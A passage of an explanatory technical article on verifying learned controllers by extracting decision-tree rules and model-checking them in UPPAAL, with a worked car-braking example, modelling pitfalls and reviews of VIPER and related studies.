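# Model checking of learned controllers through extracted rules

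## Learned controllers, extracted rules and timed automata

A learned controller is a trained program, usually a neural network, that repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses an action. Engineers call this system the plant. It could be a car, a water tank or a simulated robot. The controller and the plant form a closed loop because each action changes the plant's state, which the controller reads when it makes its next decision, one control period later.

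A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading them what it will do in every state. Some engineers therefore build and examine a simpler controller that imitates the network, such as a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a table. These extracted rules are often small and explicit enough for model checking, in which a program explores every behaviour of a model to decide whether a stated property holds. UPPAAL, developed jointly by Uppsala University and Aalborg University, is a model checker for systems in which timing matters. Its proofs apply to the model that an engineer builds and may not fully carry over to the trained network.

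### One decision and a whole run

An example is a water tank 100 cm deep. A pump raises the level by 2 cm per second while it runs, and a drain lowers it by 1 cm per second while the pump is off. Every 5 seconds, a controller reads the level and switches the pump off if the level is 90 cm or more, and on otherwise. The level starts below 90 cm.

The rule concerns single decisions, so one can check whether the controller follows it by examining the controller alone, but checking whether the tank ever overflows means considering whole runs. In the worst case, the reading is just under 90 cm, the pump runs for another 5 seconds and adds 10 cm, and the next reading is just below the rim. With a control period of 6 seconds, a reading of 89 cm leads to 101 cm and the tank overflows, although the controller has made the prescribed decision every time.

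Researchers call the two kinds of check open-loop and closed-loop verification. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on neural controllers, describes open-loop verification as certifying the network in isolation. It attributes the difficulty of closed-loop verification to the interaction between network and plant, which is even harder to analyse when the plant's dynamics are nonlinear. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a report on a contest between verification tools, gives an example of each kind in its entry on CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich. An open-loop check may show that a network still classifies an image correctly when the image is noisy. A closed-loop check may show that a car controlled by a network keeps a safe distance over some period. The same division applies to extracted rules, because reading even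 a simple tree with twenty branches answers only questions about single decisions.

### How rule extraction works

The method predates modern deep learning. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. For controllers, the usual procedure has three steps, and Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) follow it closely in *ReShap*. They run a trained network for 1,000 episodes in each test environment, record every state it visits and the action it takes there, and fit a simple model to these pairs. They tried decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression, and the trees generally did best.

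A decision tree chooses an action through a series of threshold comparisons. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, trace one case from the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Feature 12 is below 14,173.283, feature 4 is below 2,304.729 and feature 2 is below 6,694.608, so the tree selects action 7 out of nine. An image-processing neural network computes all sixteen features from the screen, and they do not represent positions or speeds. Checking the tree therefore covers only how it maps these features to an action, not how the network computes them.

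Fidelity is the share of tested states in which the extracted rules choose the same action as the network. If T is the set of test states, π the network and π̂ the rules, then

fidelity = |{s ∈ T : π̂(s) = π(s)}| / |T|.

*Understanding the data*, a web page on rule extraction, lists fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility among the qualities of good rules. Accuracy measures how well the rules match the right answers, while fidelity measures how well they match the network's answers. Rules with perfect fidelity therefore reproduce the network's mistakes.

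The figure also depends heavily on T. In the Ms. Pac-Man runs of Qian and colleagues, one network chose the same action throughout. A tree with one leaf would match it on every recorded state, but that perfect score would provide no evidence about states the runs never visited.

Once the tree is in control, a single wrong action can push the plant into a state for which the training data held no example, where the tree is likely to err again. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this with DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm that runs the tree as well as the network, labels each state the tree visits with the action the network would choose, adds these examples to the data and fits the tree again. VIPER, an extraction algorithm from 2018, refines this procedure.

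The other concern is the tree's size, since a smaller tree is easier to read and check. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) converts a network into a tree using a large set of state-action pairs, then prunes the tree with one of three strategies. However, each cut can change the action in some states, so fidelity measured before pruning no longer applies to the pruned tree.

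### An early proposal from flight control

The idea of passing extracted rules to a model checker goes back at least to 2004, when Darrah, Taylor and Skias raised it in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* for a network that had flown on a modified NASA F-15. The network estimated stability and control derivatives, which describe how the aircraft responds, but did not steer the aircraft by itself. It kept learning in flight so that the control system could adapt to a failed actuator.

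Each neuron of this network represents one cell of the input space. For each cell, the extraction algorithm finds the smallest and largest value of each variable among the training inputs that fall into it, and forms a rule from those intervals. One rule covers Mach numbers from 0.739 to 0.774 and altitudes from about 20,271 to 21,234, with similar intervals for two flow angles, and gives a range of 0.346 to 0.409 for a certain derivative.

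On a standard set of 150 flower measurements, the extracted rules agreed with the network in 82% of cases. Darrah and colleagues had no such figure for data from an F-15 simulator and were still working out how to obtain one. They compared the rules with the project's requirements documents, for instance to check whether the input ranges stayed within the specified limits. They suggested that a model checker could validate the rules but did not run one.

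Their printed rules show that that step is harder than it sounds. One rule ends at Mach 0.7738 and the next begins at 0.77404, so an input of 0.7739 matches none of the three printed rules. Model checking requires a controller output for every state the model can reach. Decision trees avoid such gaps because every comparison has exactly two outcomes. Continued learning is a harder problem because the rules describe the network at one instant, and any later change to the network requires a new extraction.

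### Timed automata

UPPAAL represents systems as timed automata. A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with clocks, which are real-valued variables that all increase at the same rate. Behrmann, David and Larsen (2006), in *A Tutorial on Uppaal 4.0*, define it as a tuple (L, l₀, C, A, E, I), where L is a set of locations, l₀ ∈ L is the initial location, C is a set of clocks, A is a set of actions, E is a set of edges between locations, and I assigns an invariant to each location. Each edge has an action, a guard and a set of clocks to reset.

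A guard is a condition that must hold before the automaton may take the edge. An invariant is a condition that must hold for as long as the automaton stays in a location. A reset puts a clock back to zero. With l for the location and u for the clock values, the automaton can do two things:

- wait for d time units, from (l, u) to (l, u + d), provided that I(l) holds during the whole wait;
- take an edge, from (l, u) to (l′, u′), provided that u satisfies the guard and that the clock values after the resets, u′, satisfy I(l′).

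One example of a timed automaton is a lamp with the locations off, low and bright. Pressing the button when the lamp is off switches it to low and resets a clock y. If the next press comes while y < 5, the lamp goes to bright; if it comes later, the lamp goes off.

Beginners easily confuse guards, which allow an edge to be taken, with invariants, which limit how long the automaton can stay in a location. Behrmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single location and one looping edge that resets the clock x. With the guard x ≥ 2 and the invariant x ≤ 3, each reset happens between 2 and 3 time units after the last one. If the upper limit moves into the guard, giving 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 with no invariant, the automaton can wait until x exceeds 3, after which it can never take the edge.

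A network of automata, which is unrelated to a neural network, consists of several automata that run in parallel, share variables and use channels to take certain edges at the same time. Larsen, Pettersson and Yi give a small example in *UPPAAL in a Nutshell*. Automaton A may leave its first location once 3 time units have passed and must leave by 6; automaton B may leave after 2 and must leave by 4. A channel synchronizes the two edges, so both automata leave at the same moment, between 3 and 4. A closed loop fits this pattern well, with one automaton for the plant, one for the controller and a channel or shared variable for each reading and each command.

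An extracted tree can be encoded in a UPPAAL model as a set of guarded edges, one for each leaf, or as a function in UPPAAL's C-like language that returns the action. According to UPPAAL's documentation, exhaustive queries do not support floating-point expressions. An engineer must therefore round or rescale a threshold such as 14,173.283, and the tool then checks the rounded rule instead of the original.

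### UPPAAL's queries

UPPAAL's current major version, 5.0.0, came out in June 2023, according to its *Changelog*. It combines exhaustive model checking with controller synthesis, learning and statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from random runs. *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* defines five forms of exhaustive query and a special condition for deadlock. In these queries, p and q stand for conditions on a single state.

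| Query | Plain reading | For the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| `A[] p` | p is true in every reachable state | `A[] level < 100`: no run overflows |
| `E<> p` | some run reaches a state in which p is true | `E<> level >= 90`: the level can reach 90 cm |
| `A<> p` | every run reaches p sooner or later | `A<> pump == 0`: the pump is off at some point in every run |
| `E[] p` | some run keeps p true from start to end | `E[] pump == 1`: the pump could run for ever (false here) |
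| `p --> q` | whenever p is true, q follows sooner or later | `level >= 90 --> pump == 0`: a high level always leads to the pump being off |
| `A[] not deadlock` | in every reachable state some action is possible, now or after a wait | the controller never gets stuck |

`A[] p` expresses a safety property, that something bad never happens. `A<> p` and `p --> q` express liveness properties, that something good eventually happens. `A[] p` holds exactly when `E<> not p` fails, and `A<> p` holds exactly when `E[] not p` fails. A single reachable bad state refutes `A[] p`, and UPPAAL can then print the run that leads there as a counterexample. To prove `A[] p`, UPPAAL has to cover the entire reachable state space.

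The liveness forms carry no deadline, so `level >= 90 --> pump == 0` would hold even if the pump stopped an hour late. To check a deadline, an engineer adds a clock and restates the requirement as a safety property. A safety property can hold merely because of a modelling mistake, for instance one that keeps the pump from ever starting. Behrmann and colleagues recommend `E<>` queries as sanity checks against this. In the lecture slides *Real Time Model-Checking and UPPAAL*, Lorber warns of models that take infinitely many actions in a finite time. UPPAAL does not check for this fault directly, and a property may appear to hold in such a model when it should not.

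Clocks take real values, so even a small timed automaton has infinitely many states. UPPAAL therefore groups clock values into zones, each the set of all values that satisfy a few inequalities such as x ≤ 4 or x − y ≤ 3. In Lorber's example of one step, the zone 1 ≤ x ≤ 4, 1 ≤ y ≤ 3 first loses its upper bounds as time passes, while x − y stays between −2 and 3. The guard x > 3 then removes the part where x ≤ 3, and resetting y leaves x > 3, y = 0. *Timed Automata*, by Bengtsson and Yi, explains that finitely many zones suffice because a clock's exact value no longer matters once it has passed the largest constant in the model. Their version of the lamp needs 8 zone states, compared with more than 50 under an older and finer division into regions.

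The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks. Zones reduce this growth in practice but do not eliminate it. Ordinary variables also multiply the number of states. Ten components with two states each have 1,024 combinations, and nine components with ten states each have a billion. A controller that reads four sensors, each with 100 possible values, has 100 million possible combinations of readings, even before clocks are added to the model.

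Papers on learned controllers often state properties in linear temporal logic (LTL) instead. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) introduces the LTL operators "next", "eventually" (◇), "always" (□) and "until" with the example of a robot in an office building. The robot must keep visiting two offices, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. An LTL formula describes a single run, and a model satisfies the formula if all its runs do. `A[] p` therefore corresponds to □p, `A<> p` to ◇p, and `p --> q` to □(p ⇒ ◇q). LTL has no direct equivalent of the two `E` forms, although a counterexample to □¬p is a run that shows `E<> p` holds. LTL operators can be nested to any depth, whereas UPPAAL allows nesting only in `-->`. To check a timed version of "until", Larsen and colleagues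 add an automaton that monitors the model and enters a location named "bad" when the property fails.

### Three objects of proof

Lorber's slides list "only the model is verified" as a weakness of model checking. With extracted rules, a proof could be about the rules alone, the rules together with a model of the plant, or the deployed network together with the real plant.

Suppose a neural network controls the water tank, and an engineer has extracted the rule "off at 90 cm or more, otherwise on" from it. The rule alone is enough to prove that it switches the pump off at 95 cm, so this is a proof about the rules. If UPPAAL confirms `A[] level < 100` for the rule together with the pump, the drain and the 5-second control period, the proof is about the rules with a plant model, and it depends on the numbers in that model. A real pump that delivers 2.5 cm per second would raise the level from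 a reading of 89 cm to 101.5 cm within one control period.

The safety of the people who live below the tank depends on the deployed network and the real plant. Suppose the network agrees with the rule in 998 of 1,000 test states, and the two exceptions are readings between 95 and 96 cm, where the network leaves the pump on. Fidelity is then 99.8%, and both proofs about the rule remain correct. But from a reading of 85 cm, the level rises to 95 cm, the network keeps the pump running, and 5 seconds later the water would reach 105 cm in a tank 100 cm deep.

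## Checking a braking rule in UPPAAL, step by step

In this fictional example, a car drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle that is initially 100 to 200 m away. A neural network decides when to brake, and an engineer has extracted the rule "brake if the distance is 30 m or less, else cruise" from it. The control period is 1 s. After a brake command, the brakes take up to 1 s to respond, and the car then slows down at 5 m/s². From 10 m/s it stops in 2 s, over a distance of 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m.

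### From the rule to a timed automaton

A single automaton, named Car, can model both the rule and the vehicle. It has an integer d for the distance in half-metres, so 30 m becomes 60, and two clocks that count seconds. Clock x measures the control period and later the braking time. Clock y measures the time since the brake command.

| Location | Time allowed there | Next location | Guard | Update |
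|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | Cruise | | choose d from 200 to 400; x := 0 |
| Cruise | x <= 1 | Decide | x == 1 | d := d − 20 |
| Decide | none | Cruise | d > 60 | x := 0 |
| Decide | none | Delay | d <= 60 | y := 0 |
| Delay | y <= 1 | Braking | | d := d − 20; x := 0 |
| Braking | x <= 2 | Stopped | x == 2 | d := d − 20 |
| Stopped | unlimited | | | |

In Cruise, the invariant `x <= 1` and the guard `x == 1` together force one reading every second, and the car is 10 m closer at each reading. Start and Decide are committed locations, in which UPPAAL allows no time to pass, so the controller decides instantly. The two edges out of Decide represent the extracted tree. In a larger tree, the guard for a leaf combines all the comparisons on the path from the root with `&&`, for instance `d <= 60 && v > 2` if the tree also tests the speed `v`.

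These guards should cover every possible reading without contradicting each other. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) treats consistency and exhaustiveness as two separate problems, along with whether the rules apply to the network at all. In UPPAAL, an overlap does little harm to a safety proof because the tool explores both edges. A gap is worse because it can end a run early. If the guards were `d < 60` and `d > 60`, a car that read exactly 30 m would have no edge to take, and its run would end in Decide without reaching the obstacle.

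The edge out of Delay has no guard, so the brakes may respond at any moment within the allowed second. The model counts 10 m of travel for every delay, even if the brakes respond at once. An exact model would multiply the delay by 10 m/s, but UPPAAL cannot copy a clock's value into an integer. The full 10 m is an over-approximation, so no real delay brings the car closer to the obstacle than the model assumes.

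The real controller keeps reading the distance while the car brakes. The model can leave those readings out because the distance only falls, so the rule keeps choosing "brake". This shortcut would be wrong for a controller that might release the brake at 12 m, as a network that disagrees with the rule could do.

Clock guards also limit the choice of time unit. Larsen and colleagues define them as comparisons with natural numbers, so a model with a brake delay of 0.5 s would need a time unit of half a second or smaller, with every other time constant rescaled to match.

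### The queries and their answers

The engineer can now state the requirements. The last two columns of the table give the results for the extracted threshold of 30 m and for a threshold of 25 m. Using 25 m changes only the two guards, which become `d > 50` and `d <= 50`.

| Query | Requirement | 30 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A[] d > 0` | the car never reaches the obstacle | true | false |
| `Car.Delay --> Car.Stopped` | every brake command leads to a stop | true | true |
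| `A[] (Car.Delay or Car.Braking) imply y <= 3` | the car stops within 3 s of the command | true | true |
| `A[] deadlock imply Car.Stopped` | no run gets stuck before the car has stopped | true | true |
| `E<> Car.Stopped` | some run gets as far as braking and stopping | true | true |

The plain query `A[] not deadlock` would fail here because nothing happens after the car has stopped. A loop on Stopped would fix that, but unless a guard limited how often it could run, it would also allow infinitely many actions in zero time, a fault Lorber warns about in the slides. It is simpler to permit a deadlock only in Stopped.

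The reachability query, `E<> Car.Stopped`, is the sanity check that Behrmann and colleagues recommend. If the engineer forgets the update `d := d − 20` in Cruise, the car never gets any closer, and this is the only query that fails. The other four hold because there is no crash, no run gets stuck, and the two requirements about brake commands are true when no command ever occurs.

The declaration also has to give d a positive initial value, such as 400, because UPPAAL evaluates a property in the initial state, before Start sets a distance. The default value of 0 would violate `A[] d > 0` at once.

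### Why 30 m passes and 25 m fails

The worst case for the 30 m rule is a reading of 30.5 m, the smallest distance on the half-metre grid at which the rule still outputs "cruise". The car travels another 10 m before the next reading, at 20.5 m, when the controller commands the brakes. It can travel up to 10 m more before the brakes respond, which leaves 10.5 m, and braking takes another 10 m. The car stops with 0.5 m left. In the best case, it reads exactly 30 m and stops with 10 m left.

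With the 25 m rule, the last reading before braking can be 25.5 m, so the first reading that triggers the brakes can be 15.5 m. After the delay 5.5 m remain, and the car needs 10 m. The counterexample, written as a trace, starts at 105.5 m:

| Time | Location reached | d | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Cruise | 211 | 105.5 m | the run begins |
| 1–7 s | Decide, then Cruise | 191 to 71 | 95.5 to 35.5 m | seven readings, all above 25 m |
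| 8 s | Decide, then Cruise | 51 | 25.5 m | 51 > 50, so the car cruises on |
| 9 s | Decide, then Delay | 31 | 15.5 m | 31 <= 50, so the controller commands the brakes |
| 10 s | Braking | 11 | 5.5 m | the brakes respond after the full second |
| 12 s | Stopped | −9 | −4.5 m | `d > 0` is false |

UPPAAL produces such a trace if the user turns on the "Diagnostic Trace" option, and its simulator can then replay the run. The negative distance means that the car needed another 4.5 m to stop. A real car would hit the obstacle at roughly 6.7 m/s, about two thirds of a second after the brakes engaged.

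Because the model is an over-approximation, the engineer has to check whether the counterexample could really occur. The tool might also return a trace in which the brakes respond after 0.2 s, which would be a false alarm. The model would still assume the car travels 10 m during the delay, whereas a real car would travel 2 m, brake over 10 m and stop 3.5 m short of the obstacle. The trace in the table is genuine, since from a reading of 15.5 m any delay of 0.55 s or more ends in a collision. The 30 m rule needs no such check, because its model includes every real delay and contains no crash, so no real delay can cause one.

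The stopping query is true for both rules, although the car crashes under one of them. Nothing in the automaton prevents d from becoming negative, so the car passes through the obstacle and still reaches Stopped. A liveness property alone would therefore have been poor evidence that the 25 m rule works.

UPPAAL can also compute the margin directly. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries* lists `inf` and `sup` queries, which return the smallest and largest values of an expression over all reachable states. `inf{Car.Stopped}: d` gives 1 for the 30 m rule, meaning half a metre, and −9 for the 25 m rule. An engineer can use this value to see how close a passing rule is to failing. The 30 m rule is very close, because at 29.5 m the worst run ends at exactly 0, which counts as a crash under the query.

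### Rounding and number ranges

The half-metre grid covers only 201 starting distances, but a real car can start between them. The proof still applies to those starts if each real distance is rounded up to the next half-metre. A real car at 30.1 m and the modelled car at 30.5 m both cruise and then move in steps of 10 m, so the real car is never more than half a metre closer than the modelled one. The real car ends with 0.1 m left, and the modelled car with 0.5 m. The proof therefore rules out a crash from every starting distance, but the half-metre margin comes from the grid.

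This works because the threshold lies on the grid, which is rarely true of thresholds produced by a training algorithm. Suppose the extracted threshold is 29.8 m and the engineer rounds it to the nearest half-metre. The model then contains the 30 m rule and passes every query. Under the real rule, a car at 29.9 m keeps cruising, so the next reading is 19.9 m, the delay leaves 9.9 m, and the car hits the obstacle. Rounding down to 29.5 m would have exposed the problem, because a lower threshold means later braking. For a requirement such as "the car never brakes without need", rounding up is the safe direction. An engineer who checks both requirements therefore needs two models, one with each rounding.

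Integer division can also cause unnoticed rounding. UPPAAL drops the remainder, as C does, and its documentation gives the example 5 / 3 → 1. If the engineer writes the guard as `d / 2 <= 30` to compare metres with metres, a reading of 61 half-metres gives 30 and triggers the brakes, although the rule's action at 30.5 m is to cruise. The smallest stopping distance is then 1 m instead of 0.5 m.

Integers also have limited ranges. By default they run from −32,768 to 32,767, and if an assignment leaves the range, UPPAAL aborts the verification without proving or refuting the property. A distance of 200 m would fit in centimetres but not in millimetres. A range the engineer declares can cause the same problem. Suppose d is declared as a number from 1 to 400, because a safe car never gets closer than half a metre. The 25 m rule then produces no counterexample, because the check aborts as soon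 as d would fall below 1.

Widening the range again and setting d to 0 whenever it would turn negative is safe with the query `A[] d > 0`, which still fails when d reaches 0. With `A[] d >= 0`, the same change hides the crash, because 0 satisfies the query. Even a negative value that exists briefly during the update would go unnoticed, since UPPAAL evaluates properties only after a transition is complete.

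### Deadlocks that hide a crash

Trying to make the model realistic can lead to a more dangerous mistake. A car cannot come to rest inside an obstacle, so the engineer adds the invariant d > 0 to the location Stopped. In UPPAAL, an automaton can take an edge only if the new values satisfy the invariant of the location the edge leads to. In the 25 m counterexample, the edge from Braking to Stopped would set d to −9, so the automaton cannot take it. It also cannot stay in Braking, where the invariant allows only 2 s, so the run ends there with d at 11.

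The invariant has removed the bad runs from the model, so every reachable state now satisfies `d > 0`, and `A[] d > 0` holds even though the rule crashes the car. Two of the other queries expose the mistake. `A[] deadlock imply Car.Stopped` fails because the run is stuck in Braking, and `Car.Delay --> Car.Stopped` fails because the car never reaches Stopped. An engineer who checked only the safety property would have no warning. The gap between `d < 60` and `d > 60` is the same type of error, and the deadlock query detects it too.

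### Behaviour missing from the model

No query can reveal behaviour that the engineer left out altogether. The braking model has one speed, one deceleration, a perfect distance sensor and an obstacle that stands still, and the 30 m rule depends on all of them:

- At 11 m/s, the car covers 11 m in each period and needs 12.1 m to brake. From a reading just above 30 m it has about 8 m left when the brakes engage, and overshoots by 4 m.
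- On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², braking takes 12.5 m, and the worst run ends 2 m past the obstacle.
- One missed reading costs 10 m, which is far more than the margin.
- A pedestrian who steps into the road 15 m ahead is outside the range of starting distances, so the proof does not apply to that case.

The usual remedy is nondeterminism. The engineer gives the model a range instead of a number, as with the starting distance, and UPPAAL tries every value. Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues do this for moving obstacles in *Model Checking Collision Avoidance of Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicles*. In their automata, an obstacle can start with any allowed position, speed and heading, and its course changes as it moves. The controller is a hand-written algorithm with no learned part, and it treats the vehicle and the obstacle like magnets that repel each other. UPPAAL Stratego, a branch of the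 tool, calls the controller as a compiled C library.

The original algorithm failed in every scenario. One counterexample showed the vehicle being drawn towards a slower obstacle. In another, the vehicle met an obstacle head-on, backed away, turned round and met it again, until the vehicle was trapped at the edge of the map. After Gu and colleagues corrected both faults, the algorithm passed all scenarios with one obstacle. Allowing that obstacle more speeds made the collision check much larger and slower. The check needed about 548,000 states and 2.7 s in a scenario with one allowed speed, and 12.3 million states and a minute in one with three, although the journey was shorter in the latter.

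With two obstacles, the tool found a collision within 7.6 s. It also verified that the vehicle reaches its destination in every run, which took 43 minutes and 227 million states. This liveness property holds despite the collision because, as in the braking model, a crash does not stop the vehicle.

Even these models leave out some behaviour. In them, obstacles keep their course for several sampling periods before turning, and none appears too close for the vehicle to avoid. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a proof that rests on them does not cover a child who runs out from between parked cars.

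### Motion that clocks cannot express

After t seconds of braking, the car has travelled 10t − 2.5t² metres. A UPPAAL clock cannot track this distance because, in exhaustive queries, its rate can only be 1 (running) or 0 (stopped). The braking model instead subtracts the full 10 m braking distance when the car stops. This is valid here only because the car always brakes from the same speed and never turns.

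For a vehicle that steers and changes speed, the combination of nonlinear motion and discrete decisions makes the verification problem undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in all cases. Gu and colleagues therefore replace the motion with a path of straight segments and assume that the vehicle never strays from it by more than a known distance, which other methods have to supply. They then only need to show that the path stays further than this distance from every obstacle. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a path can run closer to an obstacle without the vehicle hitting it.

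The remaining step is to sample the motion at fixed intervals. For acceleration a, speed v and interval ε, the vehicle advances by (v + aε/2)ε in each interval. For the braking car with ε = 1 s, this gives 7.5 m in the first second and 2.5 m in the next. These distances are 15 and 5 half-metres, so an integer model could record the position once a second without rounding. Sampling could miss a collision that occurs within an interval. Gu and colleagues exclude this by keeping ε at or below L/V, where V is the obstacles' top speed and L is the combined margin for the vehicle's and the obstacles' deviations from their paths. An obstacle then cannot cross the margin undetected within one interval.

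The size of the grid cells also matters. In *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicle Models*, the longer version of the work, Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues explain that cells that are too large exaggerate the obstacles and block paths that are really open, while cells that are too small add computing time for no benefit. They derive the cell size from the bound on the vehicle's deviation.

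### A published translation for behaviour trees

The braking rule was translated by hand, and a mistake in a single guard would have meant that the proof applied to a different rule. *BT2Automata* (Matheu, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) automates this step for behaviour trees, a related type of controller that robot programmers use to organize tasks, and proves that the translation preserves the controller's behaviour.

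A decision tree chooses an action from the current state alone, while a behaviour tree also tracks which part of the task is under way. Its leaves are actions or conditions, and each returns success, failure or "still running". The nodes above them combine these results. A sequence node runs its children from left to right and fails as soon as one fails. A selector node tries its children in turn until one succeeds. A parallel node runs all its children at once and succeeds when a set number of them do.

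A sequence or selector node with N children becomes an automaton with N + 2 states: one for each child that may be running, one for success and one for failure. The method nests one node inside another by redirecting the edges that enter and leave the inner automaton, so a tree of sequences and selectors with N leaves needs only N + 2 states at this level. The automaton for a parallel node grows faster because it has to count successes and failures. With ten children, the worst case is 32 states. Matheu and colleagues avoid most of these states by using integer counters in UPPAAL. Leaves with deadlines, such as "reach A within T time units", become small timed automata.

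In their UPPAAL example, a robot on a grid must reach goal A, recharge if its battery is at 80% or less, and go on to goal B, with a deadline for each journey. Each move uses 1% of the battery. The robot goes directly from A to B if it starts with a full battery, but stops at the charging station after A if it starts at 75%.

Unlike in the braking example, UPPAAL here searches for one run that reaches the success state, which is an `E<>` query, and the run it finds serves as a plan. The result does not show that every run of an existing controller succeeds. People write the behaviour trees as task descriptions rather than extracting them from a neural network. A network appears only in a separate experiment, where a behaviour tree supplies the rewards for training a robot arm to pick up and place a cube. The trained arm succeeded in all 100 test trials, but no model checker examined the network.

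### From a trained network to a model checker

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have extracted rules from a neural network and checked them in UPPAAL. Researchers have combined rule extraction and checking using other tools. *Practical Analysis of Neural Networks Using Constraints Solving* (2022), for example, describes a system that passes the output of off-the-shelf rule extraction tools to a constraint solver.

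The closest counterpart to the braking example is *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* by Farooq and Iqbal (2026). They trained networks to control groups of five to seven simulated drones that exchange messages while looking for targets on a 20 × 20 grid. For each drone, they fitted a decision tree to 100,000 recorded decisions and translated it into the input language of PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities.

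Fidelity on 20,000 separate decisions was 97.9%, but this required hand-designed features such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees fitted to the drones' raw observations reached only 78.2%. The trees are also much larger than the braking rule. At a depth of 15, each has about 1,800 leaves, too many to translate by hand.

Farooq and Iqbal's program converts every threshold into an integer test and rejects any it cannot convert, though it rejected none. For example, "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The two conditions are equivalent because squared distances between grid cells are whole numbers and 3.5² is 12.25. The same conversion would work for a UPPAAL guard and avoid the rounding problem of the 29.8 m threshold.

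Of 18 properties, 16 met their required levels, including all five safety properties. The drone's computed probability of collision was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. This result allows for some crashes and bounds how often they happen, whereas `A[] d > 0` in the braking example rules out crashes in every run of the model.

The bound depends on how the model treats the other drones. A joint model of all of them would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal check the drones in pairs and add up the collision probabilities. If the probability for each pair is right, the sum cannot understate the true risk. But those probabilities rely on a statistical description of the surrounding drones, drawn from 1,000 simulated episodes. Farooq and Iqbal compare the model with simulations of the original networks, and the two differ by less than 0.6 percentage points. For seven drones, the model gives a collision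 probability of 0.41% and the simulations give 0.38%. They do not claim that the model is conservative.

That agreement supports the result better than the paper's own worst-case calculation does. Farooq and Iqbal allow an error of 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in all, and conclude that the total is well below the limit of 1%, but the error alone would exceed that limit. The method also becomes less useful as the group grows. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and at 0.03% for each pair the sum is 1.35%, so the check would fail even if every pair were acceptably safe.

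## Decision trees extracted from Pong and cart-pole networks

The best-known example of extracting a decision tree from a trained network and then verifying it is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) presented in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They applied it to networks that played two versions of the video game Pong and to networks that balanced a pole on a moving cart. The properties they could prove differed greatly between the tasks, mainly because their models of the plant differed in quality.

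### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

VIPER builds on DAgger, which in each round runs the current tree, labels the states it visits with the network's actions and refits the tree to all the data so far. In the first round there is no tree yet, so VIPER records runs of the network. Unlike DAgger, VIPER fits each tree to a new sample of the data, in which states where a mistake does more harm appear more often. It fits the tree with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.

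After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds with 10 recorded runs each.

VIPER draws each state s with a probability proportional to

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

V(s) is the total reward from following the network from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in s and then following the network. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action in s.

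Suppose the controller of the water tank earns one point for every control period without an overflow, an overflow ends the run, and 100 periods remain. At 50 cm, running the pump for the next 5 seconds and leaving it off are both worth 100 points, because the network can correct the level afterwards, so the weight is 0. At 92 cm, leaving the pump on makes the tank overflow and loses all 100 points, so the weight is 100. The tree therefore uses no branches to copy the network's choices at 50 cm.

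Counting disagreements alone can favour the wrong tree. In one version of an example by Bastani and colleagues, a controller starts in the middle of a corridor. It earns 30 points for going eight cells left and then down, 29.5 for reaching the right-hand end, and nothing for reaching the left-hand end. A tree that always goes left makes the best choice in nine of its ten decisions but earns 0 points, while a tree that always goes right earns 29.5 even though it makes the best choice only in its last decision.

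In Atari Pong, where the score is points won minus points lost, the weighting made the trees much smaller:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

Harder tasks still need large trees. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189. Bastani and colleagues did not verify this tree.

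VIPER's mathematical guarantee that the extracted controller performs nearly as well as the network requires a convex loss function, so it does not cover decision trees. The weights are also less informative when a network outputs only action probabilities, as the toy Pong and cart-pole networks did, because VIPER then uses the logarithm of the probability as Q. A state's weight is therefore large whenever the network gives some action a very low probability, whether or not that action would reduce the total reward.

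The weighting also lets a tree score perfectly while often disagreeing with its network. Vasić, Petrović and colleagues (2022), in *MoËT*, trained VIPER trees for cart-pole that earned the maximum reward and matched the network's action in 97% of cases. For Atari Pong, their own method, which combines several small trees, matched the network in at most 89.6% of cases and still earned a perfect score. The VIPER trees that scored perfectly on Pong matched it less often.

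### A whole run as one formula

For the first proof, Bastani and colleagues built a toy version of Pong. A ball bounces without friction in a box 30 units wide and 20 high, and the controller moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom. The game is lost when the paddle misses the ball. The network lasted the maximum 250 steps in all 50 runs. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree, which also played perfectly.

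They then used Z3 to try to prove that the tree never loses. Z3 is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) gives the example conditions x₁ + x₂ > 10 and x₁ < 0, for which a solver can return x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 12.

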